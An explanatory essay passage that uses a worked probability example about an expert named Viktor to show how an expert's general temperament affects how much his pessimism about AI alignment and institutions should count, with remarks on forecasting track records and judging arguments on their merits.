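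Suppose Nora asks an expert, Viktor, whether alignment is hard and whether institutions will fail. Before he answers, she gives each a 50% chance and treats the two as unrelated. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that Viktor is gloomy by temperament and will be pessimistic about everything. Otherwise, he judges each question on its merits and is right 80% of the time.

| What Viktor tells Nora | Her credence that alignment is hard |
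|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Alignment is hard | 60% |
| Alignment is hard, and institutions will fail | 56% |
| Alignment is hard, but institutions will cope | 80% |

Viktor's pessimism about institutions makes Nora slightly less confident that alignment is hard, because it raises from 67% to 80% the chance that he is simply gloomy. If he were optimistic about institutions, she would know he isn't pessimistic about everything and could take his view of alignment much more seriously. For the same reason, an expert who thinks alignment is easy is more convincing if he isn't optimistic about everything else.

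The calculation changes if Viktor explains why he holds both beliefs. If he says it is because he expects a fast takeoff, Nora should examine his reasons for expecting one, since both beliefs depend on it, and she may find those reasons good.

A disposition can also be accurate. In a bank where most loan applicants lie, an employee who distrusts everybody will make better decisions than a more trusting colleague, even a cleverer one. We can find out whether gloom or cheerfulness suits a subject by checking how people's past forecasts turned out. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute were superforecasters, so their calm outlook had served them well on other world events. That counts in their favour, but a good record doesn't always carry over to a new subject, as their low forecast for compulsory AI testing suggests.

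Even if temperament explained every opinion in the debate, that wouldn't show which opinions were false. Hubinger argues that people can't correct a system whose actions are too complicated for them to follow. If he would have been pessimistic whatever the evidence, his pessimism isn't evidence about alignment, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound, and anyone can check it. The same is true of optimists, so anyone who discounts Yudkowsky's opinion for being pessimistic by temperament should also discount the opinions of people who are optimistic by temperament.
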